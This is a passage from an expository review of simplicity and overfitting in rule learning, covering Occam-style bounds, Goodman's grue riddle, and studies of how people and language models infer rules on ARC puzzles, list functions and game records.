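A lookup table gets no useful guarantee because it grows with the data. If cards had twenty two-way features instead of four, each stored card would take 21 bits, twenty for the features and one for the label. After m cards the table would take 21m bits, so the bound would be at least 21 ln 2, or about 1,460%, however large m is.

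Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*, states the general condition. The rule's length may grow with the number of cases, m, but only in proportion to m^β for some β below 1. With β = 1/2, a hundred times as many cases allow a rule ten times as long. The rule must then compress the labels, since a learner could reconstruct all m labels from the inputs and the rule, which is a much shorter string. As β approaches 1, the required number of cases goes to infinity.

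### Short rules that fit by coincidence

The theorem offers little protection against a short rule that fits a few cases by chance. For example, a learner might see three of the cards with four features: a small blue plain square, a small blue striped circle and a small red plain circle. There are eight ways to label these cards as members or non-members, and a one-word rule fits each of the eight.

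| Square | Striped circle | Red circle | One-word rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| member | member | member | small |
| member | member | non-member | blue |
| member | non-member | member | plain |
| member | non-member | non-member | square |
| non-member | member | member | round |
| non-member | member | non-member | striped |
| non-member | non-member | member | red |
| non-member | non-member | non-member | large |

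A one-word rule will fit these three cards whichever of the 65,536 card rules is the target, so its brevity is no evidence that it is right. The theorem accounts for this. Choosing among eight rules takes 3 bits, which, with δ at 0.02, gives an error bound of about 200% after three cards. The bound falls to 6% after a hundred random cards.

With few cases, the shortest rule that fits can be a list of the cases themselves. Yang and colleagues give the example of binary strings with a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. Among strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings can be shorter than a program that counts both blocks and compares them, but the list rejects 000111, which also fits the pattern.

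Description length and the size principle can also favour different rules. "Increasing numbers" has fewer conditions than "even numbers rising by two", so it is shorter in most languages. The size principle favours the narrower rule by about 3,400 to 1, or 11.7 bits, for each random triple that fits it. If the narrower rule takes 15 more bits to describe, a learner prefers the shorter rule after one such triple and the narrower rule after two, because the length penalty is fixed while the size advantage grows with each example. Under weak sampling, the narrower rule has no size advantage, so the learner prefers the shorter rule for as long as it fits.

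The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the theorem works because the learner searches a small set of rules, not because the rules are simple. Short rules form a small set because there are few short strings. Any other set as small would do as well, as long as the learner fixed it before seeing the cases.

Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for a prime m. The first is rule 16 and the second is already rule 7.6 trillion, so most of these programs would be very long. With 100 cases and primes up to 100, the set contains 25 rules. The chance that any rule in it with an error rate of 10% or more fits all 100 cases is at most 25 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07%. This seems right as a reading of the proof, but it doesn't explain why a learner should expect the target to be in one small set rather than another.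 The theorem doesn't explain that for short programs either.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg defends a more limited role for simplicity. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies the idea to sets of rules and measures a set by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 3 for the eight one-word rules, as the table shows, and 16 for the full set of card rules. If the dimension is low and the learner sees enough random cases, a rule's success on those cases is a good guide to its success on new ones. But the learner still needs prior knowledge to choose a set that contains a good rule. In a sequel, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to methods that accept a worse fit in exchange for a simpler rule.

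### Grue

Description length also depends on the language in which the learner writes the rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" makes this difficulty vivid with an invented colour word. *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* defines a thing as *grue* if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. The argument then runs as follows:

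1. Emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on up to emerald 1,000.
2. People have observed all 1,000 emeralds before now, so each one is also grue.
3. Suppose that every generalisation gains support from its instances.
4. The 1,000 emeralds then support "all emeralds are grue" just as they support "all emeralds are green".
5. But if all emeralds are grue, every emerald that nobody has observed is blue.

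The same observations would support two contradictory predictions about the next emerald. Almost everyone accepts the first two steps, so the problem must lie in the third. Some generalisations gain support from their instances and others don't, and the logical form of the argument doesn't show which are which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes the task as separating *projectible* predicates, those fit for use in predictions, from the rest.

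Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a person starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a time. Goodman introduced a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen". In that person's language, the definition of "green" mentions a time, and "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter rule.

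The choice of programming language can change the length of a rule's shortest description by only a limited amount. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through a translator, so a rule's shortest description in one language is longer than its shortest description in the other by at most the translator's length. Large amounts of data eventually outweigh this fixed difference. With three examples, however, the translator may be far longer than the difference in length between two candidate rules, so switching languages can change which rule is shorter.

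Other philosophers reply that green is a natural property and grue is not. Green things resemble one another in the light they reflect, whereas grue things include observed green emeralds and unobserved blue sapphires. This matches most people's intuition, but a learner who relies on it must already know which properties are natural, and presumably learned this from earlier inductions.

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so he preferred rules that use "green". Howard Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that this solution fails too. The fact that people have relied on a word in the past doesn't obviously explain why it should work for the next case.

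Looking at one more emerald would rule out this version of "grue", but someone could define another version with a later cut-off. Similarly, adding another factor to a polynomial produces new formulas that fit a longer list of pairs.

The designer of a program that learns from examples chooses the language for its rules. *MADIL* looks for ARC programs that keep the total description short, counting both the program and whatever it leaves unexplained in the grids. One puzzle requires taking a shape from the top-left quarter of a grid, giving it the colour of the lines between the quarters, and mirroring it to the right and downwards. The system's solution is short because its language already has patterns for divided grids and for symmetry. The solution also copies the background colour from the input instead of always using black. Both approaches fit the examples, which all had black backgrounds,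 but only copying the colour works on other backgrounds.

### Evidence that people prefer simple rules

Tenenbaum describes participants as choosing the most specific rules that fitted the examples and also met some standard of psychological simplicity. That standard excludes "powers of two except 4 and 32", but the experiment doesn't measure it. The rules participants chose were neither the smallest that fitted nor the broadest.

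In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman proposed measuring a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for it. "Red" has a length of one because it mentions one feature value, and "red and large, or blue and small" has a length of four. Feldman tested 41 types of yes/no rule built from features with two possible values, and found that the difficulty of learning a rule rose in proportion to this length. This is indirect evidence about how people choose between rules, since they might struggle to learn a rule because it is hard to remember or apply, even if they don't think it improbable.

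In two experiments reported in *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had participants learn to sort items into categories and encouraged some of them to explain why items belonged where they did. Explaining led people to look for broad patterns, which hindered their learning when the patterns had exceptions. Such prompts often help when a reliable pattern exists, so the result suggests that explaining strengthens a preference for general rules whether or not the material justifies it.

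### Do language models prefer simple rules?

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether models find the simplest explanation or merely one that works. Their puzzles use invented categories so that models can't rely on facts about real ones. In one puzzle, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The intended hypothesis is that all dalpists are rainy.

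A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. These three hypotheses explain every observation, so the answer passes the study's weaker measure, but it fails the stricter one, which requires the simplest set of hypotheses. A third score is higher when each hypothesis explains several observations. The single hypothesis explains three observations and the other three explain one each, so the longer answer scores 1/3.

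All the models scored above 80% on both measures when there was a single hypothesis to find and one level of categories. Puzzles with several hypotheses were harder. With a second level of categories, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hypotheses to find rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, every model still explained all the observations in at least 20% of puzzles but rarely found the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Meta's older Llama 3, but they still found working explanations more often than the simplest ones.

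Some of the unnecessary hypotheses only restated an observation, like entries in a lookup table. Given the observation that Shirley was a "borpin", one model offered the hypothesis "Shirley is a borpin", which explains no other observation. Another answer stated that every gomper was rainy and then that every dropant was rainy, but the second rule already followed from the first because all dropants were gompers.

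Sun and Saparov conclude that models do not match human parsimony, but they did not ask people to solve the puzzles. Three annotators only chose the best of three existing answers, following instructions to prefer concise ones, and their choices agreed with the quality score 79% of the time. The puzzles are also designed to reward broad generalisation. None of the observations about rain involve a gergit, so a cautious learner might reasonably draw no conclusion about gergits. The study is better evidence that models often miss the simplest explanation than that their explanations are wrong.

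Preferring the simplest rule can itself cause overfitting when the learner sees irrelevant information. Yang and colleagues showed this with small neural networks that evaluated nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the intermediate results are 4 and 6, and the answer is 7. One network read the complete record of the calculation so far. The other read only the part it was solving and the answers returned from smaller parts.

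The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, the final answer always equalled a value returned deep in the calculation, so a network with the full record could copy that value instead of working out the answer. They then tested both networks on expressions where the shortcut no longer worked.

| Shortcut in the training data | Full record: correct | Current part only: correct | Full record: followed the shortcut |
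|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a value returned deep in the calculation | 7.0% | 87.3% | 92.7% |
| Use a hidden intermediate value | 0.3% | 86.0% | 99.3% |
| Check whether the answer's position is odd or even | 9.7% | 99.7% | 90.3% |

The network with the full record scored at least 99.7% on new expressions from the training source with every shortcut. It could also represent the right rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a network reading everything can imitate one reading only the current part, with little increase in size. Reading the full record made an easier rule available, and training favoured it.

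These networks learned from a large training set, and the researchers planted the shortcuts deliberately, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a large language model would make the same mistake from three examples. The accompanying theorem is more general. If a learner with the full record finds a fitting rule that is shorter than any fitting rule based on the current part alone, it gets at least one part of a calculation right during training but wrong when the same part appears by itself.

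## The wrong rules that people and language models infer

In one ARC puzzle, the output is twice as wide and twice as tall as the input. Its top-left quarter repeats the input, and the other three quarters contain the input rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Some people who got this puzzle wrong copied the input four times without rotating it. Others mirrored it, and still others applied the rule to only part of it. Each of these answers could come from a definite rule close to the right one.

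LeGris and colleagues worked backwards from such answers to programs that could have produced them. Their data covered the 800 public puzzles of the original ARC collection, now called ARC-AGI-1. The method has five steps:

1. Discard trivial errors, such as blank grids, copies of the input, and grids with only one or two wrong cells. These made up 18% of wrong attempts.
2. Take a program that solves the puzzle. For half the puzzles, a person had already written one in a small language for editing grids. A language model wrote most of the others.
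3. Give a language model the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong grid. Ask it to rewrite a few lines so that the program produces that grid. The limit is two, four or eight lines, with five tries at each.
4. Delete any lines that no longer affect the output.
5. Run each program on the test input, and keep it if it reproduces the wrong grid to within two cells. (Grids of fewer than ten cells have to match exactly.)

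The language model's edits reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts. For comparison, the researchers tried more than 16 million changes to single lines of the human-written programs, which reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts on the same puzzles.

The researchers were themselves inferring a rule from a single output, and often found several programs that fitted it. To test the method, they made 148 wrong grids by altering correct programs in known ways. When the method could change up to three lines, it found a fitting program for all but one of the grids, but it found the exact program that produced the grid only about two-thirds of the time.

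### Simpler rules and wrong attributes

The programs that reproduced people's errors were usually shorter than the correct ones. In one puzzle, the solver must compare eight rotations and reflections of a framed pattern and choose the one that agrees with the coloured cells around the frame. Some wrong answers match a program that always applies the same flip, so it doesn't need fourteen of the correct program's lines.

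The method itself is biased towards short programs, because it can replace or delete lines but not add them. LeGris et al. measured this bias by running the same procedure with the correct grid in place of the wrong one.

| Puzzles | Programs for wrong answers | Programs for correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 19.1% shorter | 5.2% shorter | 13.9 points |
| Evaluation set | 24.3% shorter | 2.7% shorter | 21.5 points |

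This control probably doesn't remove all of the bias. A program that must still produce the correct grid needs most of its parts, but a change that produces a wrong grid can easily make other lines unnecessary. The method also misses wrong rules that are more complicated than the target. The result is therefore good evidence that many wrong rules are simpler than the right one, as a preference for simple rules would predict, but weaker evidence of how much simpler they are on average.

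The difference grew with the length of the correct program. Error programs were about 6% shorter when the correct program had seven lines and about 16% shorter when it had 28. People may settle for a simpler rule when the right one takes more work to find.

A language model then sorted the error programs for the training puzzles by type. The most common error, at 45.2%, was applying the right operation with the wrong attribute or value, such as picking the rightmost object instead of the least common one in the earlier example. Another 11.9% of the programs left out a step, as with the four unturned copies, and 10.8% applied the wrong transformation to the right part of the grid, as with the mirrored copies. Four other types accounted for less than 5% each, and 22.3% of the errors fitted no type. These shares are approximate, because the labels were right for at most 76% of the errors that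 the researchers had planted.

### Stopping early or overfitting

LeGris and colleagues also ran each program on the shown cases. They did the same for wrong answers from two language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. That model solved 80.6% of the training puzzles, compared with 59.9% for people on a single attempt. (Both models are well behind the current best: Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a top competition score of 91.25% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, with a special test setup.)

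| The program fits | People | Qwen, 56 puzzles | Qwen, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shown case | 77.4% | about 53% | about 59% |
| Some shown cases | 20.9% | 40.0% | 33.6% |
| Every shown case | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.3% |

The 56 puzzles are those on which people and every model setting made at least one error that the method could reproduce. The figures for people come from a much larger set, so the columns are not exactly comparable.

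Only the rules in the last row are overfitted in the strict sense. A rule in the middle row fails on a shown case, so the person or model that proposed it could have rejected it by checking the remaining examples. Such rules were about twelve times as common as overfitted ones among people's errors and about six times as common among Qwen's on the 56 puzzles.

The top row is harder to interpret, because someone who has studied the examples is unlikely to adopt a rule that fails on all of them. It seems more likely that many of these people had a better rule but applied it incompletely to the test grid, or that the search found the wrong program.

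Some evidence suggests that people form a rule from the first example or two and never check it against the rest. Among the errors that fit only some examples, 35.8% fit the first one or more in the sequence, while 16.4% fit the last one or more. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because all the examples stay on the screen. LeGris et al. compare this early stopping to *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. But they also point out that puzzle authors may put simpler examples first. A rule that ignores a later complication would then fit the early examples whatever order people read them in.

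Allowing only a few edits probably makes overfitting look rarer than it is. A person can fit every shown case by adding exceptions to a rule, but the search can't add lines. A rule based on a very different idea might need changes to more than eight lines. Both kinds of rule could be common among the half of the errors that the method did not reproduce. The 1.7% is about 0.8% of all 7,402 wrong attempts, and the data give no useful upper limit on how common overfitting is.

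### Unintended rules behind right answers

A solver can also state a rule directly, whether or not the answer is right. Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a rule with each output grid for ConceptARC's 480 test grids. They compared these rules with ones that people had written in an earlier study, and sorted them by hand:

- An *intended* rule fits the demonstrations and uses the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
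- An *unintended* rule fits the demonstrations but uses some other idea.
- An *incorrect* rule fails on the demonstrations.

One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule counted as unintended because it fitted the demonstrations but was not the intended one, and it gave the wrong output. The rule o3 gave was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit the demonstrations.

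Claude's "second smallest value" rule also counted as unintended. The table shows how often the models gave each kind of rule with a correct grid when they received the puzzles as text and could use Python.

| Correct grids from | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
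| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The figures of about 27% for o3 and 7% for people are the sums of the unintended and incorrect columns, but only the unintended rules could be overfitted.

Many unintended rules used a feature that happened to coincide with the right feature. In one puzzle, o3 had to recolour a patch that differed from its surroundings. The patch had the higher colour number in both demonstrations, so o3 looked for the largest colour number instead. To find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack, Claude chose the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. Other rules were elaborate procedures. To extract one copy of a repeated pattern, o3 gave five steps for deleting background cells and finding the shortest repeating unit, first along the rows and then down the grid.

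Sometimes a puzzle had so few plausible outputs that a poor rule had a good chance of producing the right one. In one puzzle, the correct output had a light-blue line at the top or on the right, depending on the direction of some shapes. The rule o3 stated depended instead on whether light blue already appeared in the grid, and would be right about half the time.

An unintended rule is not necessarily overfitted. Claude's bounding-box rule gives the right output on all the test grids for that puzzle. It would fail only on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape was not the sparsest.

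The rules behind wrong grids are closer to overfitting. With text and Python, o3 got 117 of the 480 grids wrong. In 61 of these (52.1%), or about 13% of the whole test, its rule fitted every demonstration but wasn't the intended one. This happened in 25.3% of Gemini's wrong grids and 20.8% of Claude's. The output agreed with the stated rule in about 98% of o3's answers, so most of its 61 errors of this kind probably came from the rule itself.

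All of these shares are far above Qwen's, which is about 7%. Differences between the models and puzzles may explain part of the gap. The ConceptARC researchers also judged by eye whether a rule in words fitted the demonstrations, which is more lenient than running a program. But a search limited to small edits would be unlikely to find a rule like o3's five-step procedure, so the figure for Qwen could well be too low. We can't make the same check for people, because the earlier study collected no rules for their wrong answers on ConceptARC.

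### Is the comparison with people fair?

People saw the puzzles as pictures, and Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested whether people given the digits would also use shortcuts in them. They reply that others have cited high scores on the same digit grids as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions, which doesn't follow if the models use the digits as shortcuts. This is a valid objection to those claims, but it doesn't make the comparison with people any fairer.

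In their tests with images, where o3 could use Python, 30% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, about the same as with text. But there were only 140 correct grids, and o3 may have used Python to convert the pictures into numbers. A model that misreads a picture can also seem to follow a strange rule.

In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They take this as a sign that the model has overfitted to the digits. But unusual symbols may be harder for the model to read, and the researchers did not examine the model's rules in this experiment.

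Even if all the unclassifiable human rules were unintended or incorrect, the total for people would be 26.1%, still just below o3's 27.2%. Without those rules, the total for people is about 9%.

The researchers judged what was intended from the designers' descriptions of the rules. One person classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements. In a separate check, four people independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

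Agreement on which rule the designers intended doesn't show that a solver should have inferred it. A rule about digit codes is reasonable for a grid of digits. Beger et al. say that they don't consider unintended rules incorrect, only different from the humanlike ones, and that shared concepts matter if people and AI systems are to work together. That seems a fair description of the unintended rules that gave correct answers, but the 61 wrong grids are more serious because the unintended rule also gave the wrong output.

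### Success without a rule that the model can state

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested models on Hero's Journey, a text adventure in which the player must defeat a guardian. In half of the tasks, the guardian's class (such as ranger) and role (such as berserker) determine which weapon works. The player reads accounts of earlier fights, which contain enough information to work out the rule, then must buy a weapon, travel to the guardian and fight. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule.

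The score for playing combines success with efficiency. If there are n options and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1)/(n − 1).

The score is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. In one task with four weapon sizes, the guardian's class determines the size unless the guardian has one particular role. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for playing and 0.00 for stating the rule, while seven people averaged 0.78 for playing and 1.00 for stating the rule.

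A player who tries the four options in random order scores an average of (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 0)/4, or about 0.36, on this measure. Gemini therefore did better than guessing, though it couldn't explain how.

Other results look much more like guesswork. In a harder task, the guardian's class determines whether its role controls the weapon's size or colour. There are six possible weapons, so trying them at random would score 0.29 on average. The six models scored between 0.23 and 0.38, and four of them scored 0.00 for stating the rule.

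Zheng and colleagues suggest that models in this task were copying weapons from the accounts. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did better when given only some of the accounts than when given all of them. Fewer accounts meant fewer weapons to copy, so a copied weapon was more likely to be right. A learner working out the rule should have improved with more accounts.

### When more reasoning helps

LeGris and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. On the 56 shared puzzles, its error programs were shorter than the control programs by 29.3% at low effort, 23.3% at medium and 18.6% at high, so more effort went with less simplification. The next table covers all the training puzzles, and its counts are each share multiplied by the number of reproduced errors.

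| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.0% | 51.0% | 72.3% |
| Wrong answers reproduced | 1,565 | 1,031 | 355 |
| Fit no shown case | 84.2% (about 1,320) | 78.6% (about 810) | 60.2% (about 210) |
| Fit some shown cases | 14.7% (about 230) | 19.6% (about 200) | 33.0% (about 120) |
| Fit every shown case | 1.1% (about 17) | 1.8% (about 19) | 6.7% (about 24) |

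The share of overfitted rules rose sixfold because other errors grew rarer, while the number of overfitted rules hardly changed. One would expect this if the model spends the extra effort checking its rules against the examples, since such a check can't remove a rule that fits them all. These counts leave out answers without a valid grid, which were much more common at high effort.

The ConceptARC results for o3 support the same conclusion. This table counts all the rules o3 stated for the text versions of the 480 grids, except the few that couldn't be classified, whether its answer was right or wrong.

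| Rule stated by o3 | Low effort | Medium effort | Low effort, Python | Medium effort, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 257 | 262 | 230 | 275 |
| Unintended, fits the demonstrations | 99 | 136 | 133 | 137 |
| Incorrect | 118 | 81 | 100 | 65 |

Without Python, o3 produced 37 fewer incorrect rules and 37 more unintended ones when it used more reasoning effort, while the number of intended rules barely changed. With Python, more effort mostly increased the number of intended rules. Each setting was run only once, and in a smaller test o3's rule stayed in the same class across three runs only 54% of the time, so small differences may be due to chance.

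Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that reasoning could make models worse at inferring rules. They showed models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that followed both normal and special rules, and asked the models to state the rules. One special chess rule let a piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

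Four of the models were reasoning models: o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3 Mini. The other four (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok 2) answer without a long chain of reasoning. Most models got more than 90% of the normal rules right. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. The other games showed similar gaps.

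The most common fault the researchers found in the failed reasoning was arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. It accounted for 40% to 61% of failures, depending on the model and game. The ARC programs had a milder version of this fault, with extra arithmetic in 10% to 16% of the programs for models' errors but only about 5% of those for people's errors.

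Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which each step of reasoning moves a belief part of the way towards the truth and adds some noise. They state a theorem that the average error falls to a minimum and then rises, so reasoning for too long does harm. The theorem fails in the simplest case, where every step is the same size and equally well aimed. Each step then multiplies the average squared error by a fixed factor and adds a fixed amount. If the factor is 0.5 and the amount is 1, a squared error of 10 becomes 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2 without ever rising. The evidence against long reasoning therefore comes from the experiments.

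Those experiments compared different models, whereas the ARC studies varied the effort of a single model. Some of the pairs were badly matched, since the version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 is far larger. But this can't be the whole explanation, because o3 did worse than GPT-4o on the special game rules but far better on the text version of ConceptARC, where it solved 77.1% of the grids and GPT-4o solved 14.6%.

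The tasks probably account for much of the difference. In ARC, every example comes with a complete output, so a solver can test a rule on each example and see where it fails. A chess record shows only legal moves, so it can't reveal that a rule also allows illegal ones. Further reasoning may then produce more elaborate rules that the model has no way to reject.

The scoring also differed. ARC scores the output, so an unintended rule can still get full credit. In the game study, GPT-4o judged whether a stated rule matched the hidden one, so a different rule would have counted as wrong even if it fitted every recorded move. GPT-4o may also have favoured its own answers, since it was one of the models tested.

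Jin et al. improved the reasoning models' performance without retraining them. They gave the models a template for identifying the relevant objects, proposing rules and checking them on further cases. They also added worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and limited each answer to 1,000 tokens (word fragments). With all three changes, accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models overtook the others. Each change also helped on its own, so the improvement can't be credited to the checking step in particular.

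## How often a rule that passes every example fails on new cases

The *conditional failure rate* is the chance that a rule fails on new cases, given that it fits every example shown. Researchers measure it by dividing the number of fitting rules that fail on new cases by the total number of fitting rules.

The failure rate of rules that fit every example differs from the share of errors that come from such rules. The share divides the same count of failures by the total number of errors. LeGris and colleagues found shares of 1.7% for people and 7.3% for Qwen on ARC puzzles. Either the share or the failure rate can be high while the other is low. Suppose two learners each propose 200 rules, and every rule that misses an example also fails on the new case.

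| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the shown cases, right on the new case | 20 | 180 |
| Fits the shown cases, wrong on the new case | 20 | 18 |
| Misses a shown case, wrong on the new case | 160 | 2 |
| Conditional failure rate | 20 of 40 (50%) | 18 of 198 (9%) |
| Share of errors from fitting rules | 20 of 180 (11%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Someone deciding whether to trust a rule that fits every example needs the conditional failure rate, which is the share of such rules that are wrong. This can differ greatly from the share of a learner's errors that come from overfitting. Learner A seldom finds a rule that fits, so overfitting explains few of its errors, but half of its fitting rules are wrong. Overfitting explains nearly all of learner B's errors, but only one in eleven of its fitting rules is wrong.

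How often a rule fails also depends on how many new cases it has to get right. A rule that is wrong on one input in ten passes a single new case 90% of the time, but eight in a row only 43% of the time. It always fails if it must match the target rule on every possible input.

### Proposing, running and revising rules

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system that Parab and colleagues later used on list functions. A language model proposes rules in words and turns them into programs. One example task turns [6, 9, 2, 1, 5, 8, 7, 2] into [6, 9, 1, 5, 8, 7, 2] and [7, 8, 0, 2, 6] into [7, 8, 2, 6]. On a task like this, GPT-4 might propose "delete the first 2", but a program for that rule gets only the first list right and turns the second into [7, 8, 0, 6]. The system would then give GPT-4 the input, the expected output and the program's output so that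 it could revise the program. If no program ever fits all the examples, the system uses the one that gets the most right.

Running the programs on the shown cases eliminates "delete the first 2", but it doesn't help choose between the other three rules below.

| Rule | Fits both shown cases? | Output for [4, 2, 8, 0, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first 2 | no | [4, 8, 0, 1, 2] |
| Delete the first 0 if there is one, otherwise the first 2 | yes | [4, 2, 8, 1, 2] |
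| Delete the first number smaller than the one before it | yes | [4, 8, 0, 1, 2] |
| Delete the third number | yes | [4, 2, 0, 1, 2] |

Qiu and colleagues saw GPT-4 make repairs like the second rule, adding an exception for the example it had got wrong. The system stops revising as soon as a program fits the examples, so it would never search for a better one.

The filter also tests the program rather than the sentence that led to it. Wang and colleagues solved 30 ARC puzzles this way, and for two of them, none of GPT-4's 64 proposed rules was correct, so a wrong or vague sentence can still lead to a working program. More often, GPT-4 failed to turn a correct rule into a correct program. When a person picked out a correct rule for each of 49 puzzles, it succeeded on only 33.

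Qiu and colleagues used a similar loop. In each round, GPT-4 proposed up to five rules, and the system kept the one that got the most shown cases right and told GPT-4 which cases that rule got wrong. On the made-up commands, three rounds solved 95 of 100 tasks with one proposal per round and 85 with five. The researchers suggest that choosing the rule with the best score on the shown cases may have favoured rules that generalise less well. Another possible cause is that they made GPT-4's output more random when they asked for five proposals, which could have lowered the quality of the rules.

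### Coloured grids

Wang and colleagues ran their system on 100 puzzles from ARC's public training set. They report that a program that fitted all the examples also gave the right test grid, except on one puzzle. The system solved 30 puzzles, so the failure rate among programs that fitted all the examples was about 3%. With so few puzzles, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on synthetic puzzles with Python solutions. They then had it write up to 2,048 programs for each of ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles. About 9% of the programs that fitted every example produced the wrong output grid for the test input.

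This figure counts programs, so puzzles with more fitting programs affect it more. Suppose one easy puzzle has 900 fitting programs, all of them right, and ten hard puzzles have ten each, nine of them wrong. The failure rate is then 90 in 1,000, or 9%, even though a fitting program picked at random for each puzzle would probably fail on any given hard one. The real data were less lopsided. For about half of the puzzles with any overfitted programs, most of the fitting programs still gave the right grid.

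Li and colleagues also gave their trained model the test input, but not the test output, before it wrote a program. This may have helped it avoid programs that work on the examples but make no sense for the test grid. A person solving an ARC puzzle also sees the test input, whereas a spreadsheet formula may have to handle entries that nobody has typed yet.

### Lists of numbers

Parab and colleagues give counts from which we can calculate the rate for list functions. They ran the system, with GPT-4o, five times on 100 tasks, with 11 trials per task and one more example before each new trial. In 3,377 trials, at least one program fitted every example, and in 825 of these (24%) no program with the top score got the held-out list right. (The printed counts add up to 5,509 trials instead of 5,500, so a few of them must be slightly off.)

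Programs that fit every example accounted for 39% of all failures on held-out lists, compared with 7.3% for Qwen on ARC, though the 39% came from running the programs the system wrote and the 7.3% from reconstructing rules from wrong answers.

The rate depended heavily on whether any of the 64 rules in words was correct, as judged by a language model.

| Among the 64 proposed rules | Trials with a fitting program | Failed on the held-out list |
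|---|---|---|
| At least one was correct | 2,338 | 85 (4%) |
| None was correct | 1,039 | 740 (71%) |

When GPT-4o had not proposed the right rule, a program that fitted all the examples was more likely to be wrong than right. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since some rules are both harder to find and easier to confuse with others.

The first trial of each task came before any examples, so every program fit. If the 24% counts all 500 of these trials as failures, the rate for the rest is about 11%, and the 71% drops to about 45%. But the scoring also makes the rate look too low, because a trial counted as a success if any one of the tied programs got the held-out list right. When Parab and colleagues averaged over the tied programs instead, overall accuracy fell from 62.0% to 48.7%.

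A single held-out list is also an easy test. Even when no program fitted all the examples, the best one got the held-out list right in 40% of trials. Parab and colleagues report that 45.4% of the programs that passed the held-out case did not match the true rule, according to their language-model judge. The judge may have made mistakes, but many programs seem to have passed by luck.

Wang and colleagues also tested list functions and described false positives as rare across their datasets. They always gave GPT-4 eight examples, while Parab's trials started with none. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

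### Strings

The software in *SynGuar* returns only programs that fit every example, so the failure rate among such programs is one minus its accuracy. A program counts as correct only if it is equivalent to the target, so even one that is nearly right counts as wrong.

| | Examples | Correct runs | Tasks correct in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First synthesiser | 4, random | 176 of 512 (34%) | 0 of 16 |
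| First synthesiser | about 197, random | 481 of 512 (94%) | 14 of 16 |
| Second synthesiser | 4, random | 121 of 177 (68%) | 33 of 59 |
| Second synthesiser | about 357, random | 159 of 177 (90%) | 53 of 59 |

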